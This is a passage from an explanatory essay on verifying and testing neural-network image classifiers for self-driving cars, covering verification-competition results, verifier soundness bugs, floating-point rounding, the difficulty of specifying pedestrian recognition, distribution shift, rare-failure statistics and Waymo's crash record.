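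The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. The largest network in the table has 138 million weights, and none of its tasks went undecided, although some allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers in the ViT set are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 of their 200 tasks. A transformer multiplies computed quantities together and uses exponentials to convert scores, and straight lines enclose these operations less tightly than they enclose max(0, …).

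The transformers were also poor classifiers. To make proofs possible, the researchers cut them down to two or three layers and trained them partly on attacked images. The resulting networks correctly classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. The radius was ε = 1/255, or one brightness level, which is a barely visible change. A proof for one of these networks therefore shows that, on an image it classifies correctly, its answer stays correct under any change that small.

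Larger radii are possible, but with lower accuracy. For the Challenging Certified Training tasks, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used networks trained to make their robustness easier to prove. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for a radius of 2/255 classify 84–85% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with only 57–58% for those trained for 8/255. Before selecting the competition tasks, he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. It left 5% of the 60,000 cases undecided overall, and 14% for the worst network. These rates represent ordinary test images better than the competition results do, because nobody had filtered out the easy images.

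The traffic-sign results show that networks with good measured accuracy can still have counterexamples in most of the tasks set for them. The three networks restrict most of their weights to +1 and −1 so that they can run on small processors. They recognize between 82% and 96% of German test signs. The proposers picked three images for each network and tested each image at five radii from 1 to 15, presumably in brightness levels. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 tasks, and no tool proved the network robust in any of the 45.

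Changes of camera position are closer to what a vehicle encounters than independent changes to each pixel. The MetaRoom tasks concern whether the classifier keeps its answer for all pixel values within the ranges computed for a camera movement or turn. The 93 proofs cover only very small movements. The proposers give a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of a quarter of a thousandth of a degree as examples.

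In the YOLO tasks, the detector passes if at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. The 66 proofs therefore concern missed objects. A detector could satisfy the property while also detecting many objects that aren't there.

### When "proved" is wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but trusting a "proved" verdict usually means trusting thousands of lines of code. The competition's organizers don't know the right answer to most tasks, so they accept "proved" unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a tool that always guessed "proved" would gain points on average as long as counterexamples turned up for fewer than one in 16 of its guesses.

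SobolBox, an entrant written by Sarthak Das at the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports a proof if none of them violates the property. Das describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", which makes them test results rather than proofs. Only two of SobolBox's answers in the main track counted as incorrect, so it can be hard to tell a good search for failures from a proof by the competition's scoring.

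The ViT tasks provide no reliable way to check a reported proof. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 tasks as proved, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. Nothing contradicted the extra 77 proofs, because the proposers had removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded and no tool found a counterexample in the rest. Those proofs may be correct, but ACT proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 tasks, against 127 for α,β-CROWN, and gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. In 2023 the verifier Marabou also reported every ViT task as proved, and the organizers later found its result to be unsound.

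Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to catch such errors. They needed networks with counterexamples that they knew about but verifiers would not easily find. For each of 26 small networks, they generated random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers, and for ten of those inputs they chose a point near the edge of the surrounding neighbourhood. They then trained the network to give the wrong class, by a small margin, at each chosen point and the right class at every point that an attack reached. Afterwards they attacked each neighbourhood from 1,000 random starting points with 5,000 steps each, and again with AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained hidden.

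Any "proved" verdict on one of these 206 neighbourhoods is false. Multiplying the published percentages by the number of hidden counterexamples in each network gives the following counts:

| Verifier | Hidden counterexamples in supported networks | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 206 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 |
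| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 206 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same two networks, and for the same reason. Both use a software library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. The networks contained a layer that averages the values in a small window as it moves across the image. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and when it moved by less, the library silently computed wrong bounds. An engineer who had run both tools and found them in agreement might have taken this as independent confirmation. The developers have since corrected the error. Marabou's 29 false proofs came from two transformers and one other network. Its developers suspect the connection to an outside optimization program, but nobody has established the cause.

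A verifier that produces no false proofs on SoundnessBench may still be unsound. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou proved nothing on the networks with averaging layers, even where no one had planted a counterexample, so they had little chance to produce a false proof there. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately inserted errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. On four networks, they shrank the computed ranges until a false proof appeared, which took a reduction of 26% to 50%. Tests on those four networks would therefore not have exposed a bug that made every range 10% too narrow.

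The 2026 competition included 60 new tasks of this type. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and gave one incorrect answer. NeuralSAT found 13 and gave eight incorrect answers. Over the whole main track, Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect answers for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These figures combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, which are much less dangerous because running the network once reveals them. Agate, a new tool, had 955 incorrect answers, and its author reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI programming assistant.

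A better safeguard would be a proof that a second, much simpler program can check. For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.3, such a proof consists of the two cases and their bounds, 0.4 and 0.9, and a reader can check it in a minute. Some verifiers already produce such proofs for larger networks, but the competition doesn't yet require them, though its organizers describe doing so as a longer-term goal. Until then, an engineer who relies on a "proved" verdict also relies on the verifier's code and every library it uses.

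### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Even a correct proof may be about a slightly different function from the one the vehicle computes. Many verification methods treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Because of this rounding, the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same weighted values in a different order may therefore produce slightly different scores.

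The two-neuron network shows how rounding can undermine a proof. At ε = 0.49999999, splitting on h1 proves a margin of at least 0.00000002. The input (1.0, 0.00000002) lies in the set, and its exact scores are h2 = 1.00000002 and h1 = 0.99999998. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds both scores to 1, so the computed margin is zero and the program violates a property that is true of the formula.

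Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. A lower bound that should be −0.00000001 may come out as zero or slightly above it, and the tool would then report a false proof. Developers can prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The PyRAT team states that its tool remains sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. The team makes no such statement for graphics processors, which PyRAT and most other leading tools use for large networks.

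The competition had to decide what counts as a counterexample under these conditions. In earlier years the organizers accepted one that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. This enlarged the set of inputs, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned points for a "counterexample" just outside the original set. In 2026 the organizers changed the rules:

- The input has to lie within the stated set exactly, with no tolerance.
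- The organizers run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and ignore the output that the tool reported.
- If the computed output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof loses points.
- If the output violates the property only after an allowance of 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof.

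These rules make the verdicts reproducible, but they don't remove the gap between exact and computed scores. Under the third rule, the input (1.0, 0.00000002) would count as a valid counterexample, and a tool that had correctly proved the property for real numbers would lose 150 points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may depend on numerical details of how the network runs, and that no fixed reference program can settle them for every implementation.

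Rounding probably matters little for most images, because it changes the answer only when two scores are almost equal. An engineer can allow for it by proving that the margin exceeds some positive amount, such as 0.001, and showing separately that rounding in the vehicle's software never changes the margin by that much. Manufacturers often convert a network's weights to 8-bit numbers so that the network runs faster on a small chip, but this changes the scores far more than 32-bit rounding does. The converted network is a different formula, so a proof about the original doesn't apply to it unless someone also bounds the difference between the two networks' scores.

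## Why correct recognition cannot be fully written as a specification

A verifier can prove that a classifier keeps its answer while an image changes slightly, but this does not show that the classifier recognizes pedestrians. Many researchers doubt that any proof about the network could show that. Their argument is short:

1. A proof shows that a network conforms to a specification.
2. Nobody can state, in terms of pixels, which images show a pedestrian.
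3. Therefore no proof can show that a classifier recognizes pedestrians.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry asked in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) how to specify the part of a car's software that tells humans from other objects. They thought writing a specification might be impossible where the task is a version of the Turing test, in which the only standard is human judgement. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing such systems, describes writing such a specification as "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

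The statement about proofs is true by definition, since a verifier only compares a formula with a written condition, but the statement about pixels is harder to assess.

### Pedestrians in terms of pixels

A specification usually consists of preconditions on the input and postconditions on the output (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025, *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*). For a pedestrian classifier, the postcondition that the output is "pedestrian" is easy to write, but the precondition that the image shows a pedestrian is difficult.

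Correct behavior can be fully specified for some networks. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that turned a network trained to add numbers into ordinary program code. A proof then showed that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. This was possible because mathematicians already had an exact definition of addition. People can define a pedestrian as a person on foot, but that definition does not specify which brightness values in a frame show one.

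Exact specifications in terms of pixels exist in principle. A list giving the right answer for every possible frame would be a complete specification, but the running example has 256 to the power of 60,000 possible frames, a number with about 144,000 digits, so nobody could write the list. A second neural network is also an exact rule about pixels, and an engineer could try to prove that the classifier always agrees with it, but the classifier would then have to copy the second network's mistakes. Engineers still lack a rule about pixels that people have good reason to accept as right.

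Even a complete list of images and their correct labels could not settle every case, because a distant person and a signpost can produce exactly the same few dark pixels. Either label for that image would be wrong for one of the two scenes. Whether a classifier is right therefore depends on the scene as well as the image, and a condition on pixels alone cannot express this.

The argument therefore holds for proofs that refer only to the network and its input pixels. It does not rule out a proof that adds a premise about how scenes produce images, or a proof of a weaker property.

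### Stability and correctness

Verifiers usually prove a property that is weaker than correctness but easy to confuse with it. In the table, *S* is the neighbourhood of an image *x*, and *x′* is any image in *S*.

| Property | Condition for every *x′* in *S* | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) | nothing beyond the choice of *x* and *S* |
| Agreement with the label | *f*(*x′*) = label of *x* | the right class of *x* |
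| Correctness | *f*(*x′*) = true class of *x′* | the right class of every image in *S* |

Agreement with the label is correct only if the label is right and the true class is the same throughout *S*. People have to judge both conditions by looking at images, and the verifier uses their judgement without checking it.

A program that always answers "no pedestrian" is stable around every image at every radius, but it misses every pedestrian. It can still score well on certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and provably keeps labeling correctly under any change within a given radius. In the running example, its certified accuracy is 90%, the same as its ordinary accuracy, but both are zero on the images that contain a pedestrian.

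Only a program that always gives the same answer can be stable around every possible image. Suppose a classifier labels one frame "pedestrian" and another "no pedestrian". No two brightness values differ by more than 255, so an engineer can turn the first frame into the second in 128 steps, each changing every value by at most 2 levels. If the classifier were stable at a radius of 2 levels around every image, none of these steps could change its answer, and both frames would have the same label. Engineers can therefore reasonably demand stability only around selected images, and they need some knowledge of the true classes to select them.

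### Neighbours whose true class has changed

Requiring agreement with the label can also be too strict. Suppose that in a night-time frame a distant pedestrian is only 4 brightness levels lighter than the road behind. At a radius of 4 levels, *S* contains an image in which the pedestrian has the same brightness as the road and is invisible. A human viewer couldn't see the pedestrian in that image either, but if the classifier answers "no pedestrian", the verifier reports a violation.

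A specification can contradict itself even at a radius of 2 levels. Darkening the pedestrian by 2 levels gives the same image as lightening that patch of an otherwise identical empty road by 2 levels. If the specification requires "pedestrian" throughout the neighbourhood of the first frame and "no pedestrian" throughout the neighbourhood of the empty one, no classifier can satisfy it, because the shared image would need both labels.

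In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often verifiers report violations that a person would not count as errors. They call these false alarms from the verifier "false positives", but the term also describes an unrelated error, in which a classifier reports a pedestrian who isn't there. "Excusable counterexamples" is a less confusing name, because a knowledgeable person would accept the network's answer for that image.

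Afzal and colleagues ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 1,000 randomly chosen handwritten digits from MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, testing three networks for each dataset. The radius was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 brightness levels, and they also tried 0.05 for the digits. The verifier found too many counterexamples for people to inspect, so a panel of other networks classified them, nine for digits and 13 for photographs. A class was normally accepted if at least three of the nine, or four of the 13, had chosen it. For one of the three tested networks for each dataset, the researchers then checked the panel's results by eye.

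| Counterexamples examined | Total | Excusable according to the panel | Excusable according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all networks and radii | 3,320 | 190 (5.7%) | not checked |
| Digits, one network at radius 0.03 | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| Photographs, all networks | 2,231 | 75 (3.4%) | not checked |
| Photographs, one network | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the published counts. The paper's summary gives 6.9% and 1.95% as the general rates, but these match only the results for single networks. It also gives 12.86% for the digits that people checked, but the counts give 11.4%.

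The panel was a poor substitute for people, identifying only 35 of the 79 excusable digits and 8 of the 35 excusable photographs. Even by the human count, about nine in ten of the checked counterexamples were real errors. In the published examples of excusable digits, the original image was already ambiguous; for instance, a 0 could pass for a 6. A single label was too narrow for these images even before the small change in brightness exposed the problem.

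Afzal and colleagues therefore tried a more lenient specification that allows any class the panel accepts for the original image. For the digit network that people had checked, the number of proofs rose from 294 to 307 out of 993 images, and the excusable share of the remaining counterexamples fell to 3.2%. This would not work for a classifier with only two classes. If both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" are acceptable for a doubtful frame, every answer meets the specification, so a proof gives no information about whether the classifier recognizes pedestrians correctly in that frame.

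### Tolerance to brightness and rotation

An engineer who cannot define a pedestrian can still specify that a classifier's answer should not change when the image gets slightly darker. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, a tool that checks such partial properties. It requires the classifier's top answer for the altered image to be among its *k* most likely answers for the original. If *k* is greater than 1, the classifier can change its answer from African elephant to Asian elephant and still meet the specification, as long as Asian elephant was among the top *k* answers for the original.

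VeriVis runs the classifier on every image that a simple change, such as a rotation, can produce, instead of analysing the network's formula. This is possible because brightness values are whole numbers, so the number of distinct images is limited. For example, making every value in a frame lighter or darker by the same amount, up to 50 levels, gives at most 101 images, counting the original. If the classifier gives the same answer for all of them, that is a complete proof. The method needs no access to the weights, so Pei and colleagues could apply it to commercial services from Google, Amazon and others. Across 15 vision systems and 12 properties, it verified the property for 31.7% of the test images on average. It also found thousands of violations, and retraining a network on them reduced violations by up to 60.2%.

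These properties are easy to state and, for many networks, easier to check than independent changes to every pixel. But VeriVis compares the network's answers before and after a change, so the program that never reports a pedestrian would always pass. Subtracting 50 from every pixel value also imitates dusk only crudely, because dusk brings headlights, long shadows and more camera noise. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that realistic lighting with shadows produces a far larger set of images, and that a probabilistic check may be all that is possible for sets of that size. An engineer could keep adding properties for rain, blur and fog without ever knowing whether the list was complete.

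### From a description of the scene to its pixels

A more ambitious reply is to write the precondition about the scene, where "a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead" has a plain meaning. A program *g* then draws the image that the camera would record of each scene *s*, and the specification becomes:

for all scenes *s* in a stated set that contain a pedestrian: *f*(*g*(*s*)) = "pedestrian"

The true class now comes from the description of the scene, so nobody has to recover it from the pixels. This is a condition on correctness, and the program that always answers "no pedestrian" fails it.

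Describing the scene also makes it easier to specify realistic changes. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel in the image. A neighbourhood defined by pixel distance would have to be enormous to include the turned view, so it would also include a vast number of images that no camera movement could produce.

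The method cuts a picture into objects, moves or rotates each one according to the state of the scene, and puts the picture back together. It then computes a lower and an upper bound for every pixel, each a linear formula in the quantities that describe the scene. A verifier can carry these bounds through a network that uses images to steer, and then through the equations of motion, to enclose every state the system could reach next. For example, in a picture of two linked arms with the first joint between 45 and 50 degrees and the second between 10 and 13, two numbers are enough to describe the whole set of possible images.

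Estornell and colleagues tested the method on simulations of the linked arms, a pendulum, and a pole balanced on a cart. A program draws each picture from a few numbers, so *g* can be exact. Nobody has a comparable formula for a city street with its coats, umbrellas, wet asphalt and reflections.

Engineers can instead train a generative model to draw the images. Dolcetti and colleagues mention earlier work that used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, to map the states of a system to plausible camera images. The guarantees proved in that work hold for the images the model could draw. Estornell and colleagues warn that a set of images from a learned model may not include everything the real camera could record. If the training photographs contained nobody in a wheelchair, the model may never draw a person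 in one, and a proof based on the model would not cover that case. Engineers have to measure how well the model matches the street by comparing its output with a sample of real photographs.

### A condition on the vehicle

Seshia and colleagues instead recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle and leaving the classifier without its own formal specification. In their example, a car must keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. An engineer can write this requirement in metres without mentioning pixels or pedestrians. The toolkit in *VERIFAI* follows the same approach, running the perception software inside a simulated vehicle and checking whether the vehicle meets a condition.

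A condition on the distance a car must keep from pedestrians focuses attention on the errors that affect safety. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist and brakes in time satisfies the condition. Uber's test vehicle in Tempe, which detected the pedestrian and still struck her, violated any such condition.

The engineer still has to assume something about the classifier. If its answers could be anything, it might miss every pedestrian, and no braking software that depended on it could be proved safe. The engineer could assume a measured error rate, for example, but the proof would then give a probability of safety rather than a certainty.

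The proof also needs a model of the traffic around the car. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the relevant variables for a city street at rush hour. Engineers often handle such uncertainty with a model that allows more than could happen, so that a proof errs on the safe side. In traffic, this can make the proof impossible. If the model allows a pedestrian to step out from behind any parked van at any moment, a car that passes close to parked vans can be proved safe only if it drives very slowly.

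### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The same difficulty is central to a broader dispute about AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI systems should provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, which would have three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof. Seshia co-wrote the paper, which is consistent with his doubts about specifying perception, because a safety specification can describe harm to people without defining what a person looks like in pixels.

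Dalrymple and colleagues consider tests alone insufficient because testers can overlook failures that an attacker later finds, and because conditions change. In their example, a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene probably fails less than once per million miles under the same conditions, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Even without that change, the conclusion is rather generous, because by the rule of three, a million miles without a failure supports an upper limit of about three failures per million miles at 95% confidence.

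Critics object that a proof applies to a mathematical description, not to the world. Engineers can prove that a car's software follows its design, but the proof will not cover a defective sensor or a child who runs into the road unless someone has modelled them accurately. No car on sale comes with a proof that it will not crash, and a buyer could not easily check that her car matched the one in such a proof. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to produce formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

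Defenders of the proposal reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theoretical understanding has since reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Defenders also say that designers can build new systems whose safety is easier to prove, and that they can bound a probability without being certain about the world. Critics answer that the rules for bridges are written for a builder who wants the bridge to stand. They see little value in a guarantee short of near-certainty when an adversary is searching for the one case the model leaves out.

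For a pedestrian classifier, the disagreement is about the quality of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include every relevant effect and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little. Seshia and colleagues expected this kind of model to produce too many false reports of danger in traffic. The critics seem right that no one can currently give an absolute guarantee for a city street. Their objection is weaker against a probability bound that explicitly depends on measured quantities, although the bound can be no better than the measurements.

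### Labelled images as a specification by example

A test set does not require a definition of correct recognition. A labeller who marks a frame "pedestrian" gives the right answer for that frame without having to explain why it is right. The 10,000 labelled images in the running example are 10,000 entries from the list that nobody could write in full. With earlier frames or lidar data from the same moment, she can sometimes tell whether a few dark pixels are a person or a signpost, which no rule about that single image could do.

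To measure a miss rate, engineers need correct labels only for the images they sample. The binomial calculation extends the result to the rest of the distribution, where nobody has specified the right answers. The measured 1.2% is therefore evidence about pedestrian recognition, while a proof of stability is not until someone adds a label. However, if all 10,000 frames come from daylight drives, the test set has no labels for night images.

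## From test images to a classifier in use

The classifier in a car on the road receives images that nobody has labelled or tested it on. The mix of these images may differ from the mix in the test set, or the images may lie outside the set that a proof covers. Engineers can check for some of these problems.

### More night driving than in the test

Suppose engineers test a pedestrian classifier on 2,000 images that contain a pedestrian, 1,800 taken by day and 200 at night. It misses 9 by day and 10 at night. An operator then uses the classifier in a taxi service where half of the pedestrian images are taken at night.

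| | Day | Night | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in each condition | 0.5% | 5% | |
| Share of pedestrian images in the test | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95% |
| Share of pedestrian images in the service | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.75% |

The miss rate almost triples, although the classifier performs exactly as it did before in each condition. The 95% interval from the test, 0.57% to 1.48%, does not contain the rate in service. The interval accounts for chance in drawing images from the test mix, but the service has a different mix. Statisticians call this change distribution shift.

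The table also contains the repair. If the engineers know the miss rate in each condition and the share of each condition in service, they can multiply and add:

miss rate in service = Σ (share of condition *c* in service) × (miss rate in condition *c*)

This reweighting amounts to counting each night image in the test five times and each day image 0.56 times, so the result depends heavily on a few images. The 10 misses in 200 night images give an interval from 2.4% to 9.0% for the night miss rate. Even if the daytime rate were exactly 0.5%, the rate in service could be from about 1.5% to 4.75%. An engineer who expects a lot of night driving should collect more night images, since more daytime images would hardly narrow this range.

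The shares must also be of pedestrian images, and it is easy to use shares of driving time by mistake. If the taxis drive half their hours at night but a daytime frame is three times more likely to show a pedestrian than a night frame, only a quarter of the pedestrian images come at night, and the miss rate is 1.6%.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, uses reweighting to compare its cars with human drivers. By its figures to December 2025, human drivers have 1.98 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 7.47 in San Francisco. Waymo weights the human crash rates in its four cities by the miles its own cars drove in each, which gives its published benchmark of 3.90. If Waymo had driven half of its San Francisco miles in Phoenix instead, the benchmark would have been about 3.0, even if nobody drove any differently. Waymo makes a similar adjustment within each city, because people crash more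 often in dense districts than in quiet ones.

### Conditions that nobody sampled

Reweighting assumes that within each condition, the images in service resemble the tested ones. If all 200 night images show dry, lit streets, the 5% error rate may be far too low for an unlit road in the rain. The engineers could split "night" into finer conditions, but each would have fewer images and a wider interval. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent, such as rain, glare or roadworks, make 1,024 combinations.

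If the test included no images of a condition, the engineers have no miss rate to put into the formula, but they can still work out the worst case if they know how common the condition is. Suppose 2% of the pedestrian images in service show fog and the test included none. The miss rate in fog could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate is between 2.7% and 4.7%. An average in that range may be acceptable, but the classifier could still miss every pedestrian in fog. The engineers can't do even this calculation for a condition that nobody has thought of, because they don't know its share.

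### Failures too rare to measure

Testing more images from the right mix would solve a problem of sample size, but very low failure rates would require more images than anyone could test. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, about software that must fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. They noted that software does not wear out, and that a program is either correct or incorrect for a given input, so its failures look random because the inputs are random. The same is true of a trained network, which normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image.

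The rule of three also applies to a system that fails at a constant rate, with hours in place of images. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most λ per hour takes about 3/λ hours of testing without a failure. A failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours corresponds to a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so the test needs 30 billion hours without a failure, or about 3.4 million years on one machine. Butler and Finelli calculated only the average time to a first failure, which is 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

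Engineers usually repair the faults they find and test again, and they might hope to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over five repairs. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the flight target. If the trend continued, programmers would have to find 23 faults, and the last one would take 340,000 years to appear. The frequent faults appear first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear. Retraining a classifier on the images it got wrong probably has the same problem.

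Engineers can run an image classifier on stored images much faster than a car could record them, which gives it one advantage over flight software. But the calculation needs new, independent images with correct labels. Rerunning the network on the same drives adds no evidence, and simulated images count as evidence only to the extent that the simulator matches real driving conditions.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. For a maximum failure rate *F* per mile and a confidence level *C*, the number of failure-free miles is

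n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − F)

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. With *F* = 0.0000000109 and *C* = 95%, the formula gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

| Rate to support at 95% confidence | Operation without a failure |
|---|---|
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles (US drivers, 2013) | 3.9 million miles |
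| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US drivers, 2013) | 275 million miles |
| One failure per billion ten-hour flights | 30 billion hours |

The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Driverless Future calls such conclusions untenable because of mistakes in the statistics. One weakness is that the formula treats deaths as separate events, though a single crash can kill several people. Correcting this would make the required distance longer, because there are fewer fatal crashes than deaths and the benchmark would be lower. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that the calculation ignores any confidence engineers had before the driving began.

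### 271 million driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could drive enough miles to demonstrate a low death rate before putting cars on sale. At the time, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had covered 1.3 million miles. Fleets have since grown much faster than the two assumed. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million each quarter. Waymo drove most of those miles after opening to passengers, so the conclusion about testing before release still holds.

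Waymo's record on injuries is strong, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate is based on roughly 180 crashes, which gives a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.78, and even the upper limit is about a fifth of the human rate. The interval doesn't include the uncertainty in the human rate, which Waymo raises to allow for injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's rate in the data to December 2025 would be about 73% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an outside study in which the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

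Serious injuries are rarer, but the difference from human drivers is still too large for chance to explain. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, its cars had no crashes with a serious or fatal injury in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, while human drivers would have had about 11. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of having no such crashes over that distance.

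The same record cannot yet show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Its 271.3 million miles are just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but they were not free of deaths. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, and two of them, in San Francisco and Arizona, appear to fall within the period. Waymo does not seem to have been at fault in any of the three. But the human death rate also includes crashes in which the driver was blameless, so a fair comparison has to count the two crashes within the period. Two events in 271.3 million miles give an interval from about 0.09 to 2.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the human rate is well within it. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach 8.8 billion miles in a little over 40 years.

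All these intervals treat the fleet as a single unchanging system. Waymo reported about 57 crashes of any kind per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026, so the average over all its miles does not describe any particular version of its software. Bryan Reimer of MIT makes this objection in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The roads the cars drive on have changed too. Waymo's comparison used human crash rates on surface streets and left out freeways, where the company began to carry passengers in California in November 2025. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and six days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Sataua reports that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and a round of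 corrections. Nobody was hurt in the recent incidents, and they do not contradict the figures for city streets, which exclude freeways.

A crash record is at best indirect evidence about an image classifier. Waymo's cars also carry lidar, and remote staff can help them in difficult situations. If the camera's classifier misses a pedestrian but the lidar detects her, the miss does not appear in the crash record. The crash rate can therefore be low even when the classifier's miss rate is high, so an engineer could not rely on that record to justify using the same classifier in a car without lidar.

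### A billionth of the neighbourhood

Fleet miles and test images are samples of what happens by itself. An attacker looks for what almost never does. Suppose the classifier fails on one billionth of the images in a neighbourhood with a radius of 2 brightness levels. An engineer tests a million images drawn at random from the neighbourhood. The probability that she finds no failure is

(1 − 0.000000001)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.001) ≈ 99.9%

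She would need about three billion images for a 95% chance of finding one failure. If random camera noise alone determined which of these images the classifier received, she could reasonably ignore a failure this rare.

An attacker who knows the network's weights may find it easily. In a simplified example, a classifier's margin (the pedestrian score minus the other score) changes by one unit whenever one of the frame's 60,000 values changes by one brightness level. Lightening lowers the margin at some values, and darkening lowers it at others. The margin starts at 2,078 units.

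- **Random changes.** Each value moves by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 levels with equal probability. The gains and losses mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is √(60,000 × 2), or about 346 units. Using up the margin takes a total six standard deviations from zero in the harmful direction, which happens about once in a billion draws.
- **Chosen changes.** The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the effect of each value on the margin, and so learns which way to move each one. Moving 1,040 values by 2 levels in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 2,080 units, and the classifier fails. That is under 2% of the values in the frame.

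If the attacker had moved all 60,000 values, the total would have been 120,000 units, or 346 standard deviations. Random sampling covers almost none of the range that a directed search can reach, and the difference grows as images get larger.

In real networks, the gradient describes the margin only near the current image, so a search that follows it can get stuck. Heavy attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues planted. A failed search is still better evidence than a million random images, but nobody can turn it into a probability. Goodfellow and Papernot thought the models of their day were so easy to break that tests on unusual inputs were enough to expose the flaws, but they expected this to change as defences improved. A sound proof for the whole neighbourhood settles the matter because it also covers the billionth part.

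### Fog, dirt and unfamiliar objects

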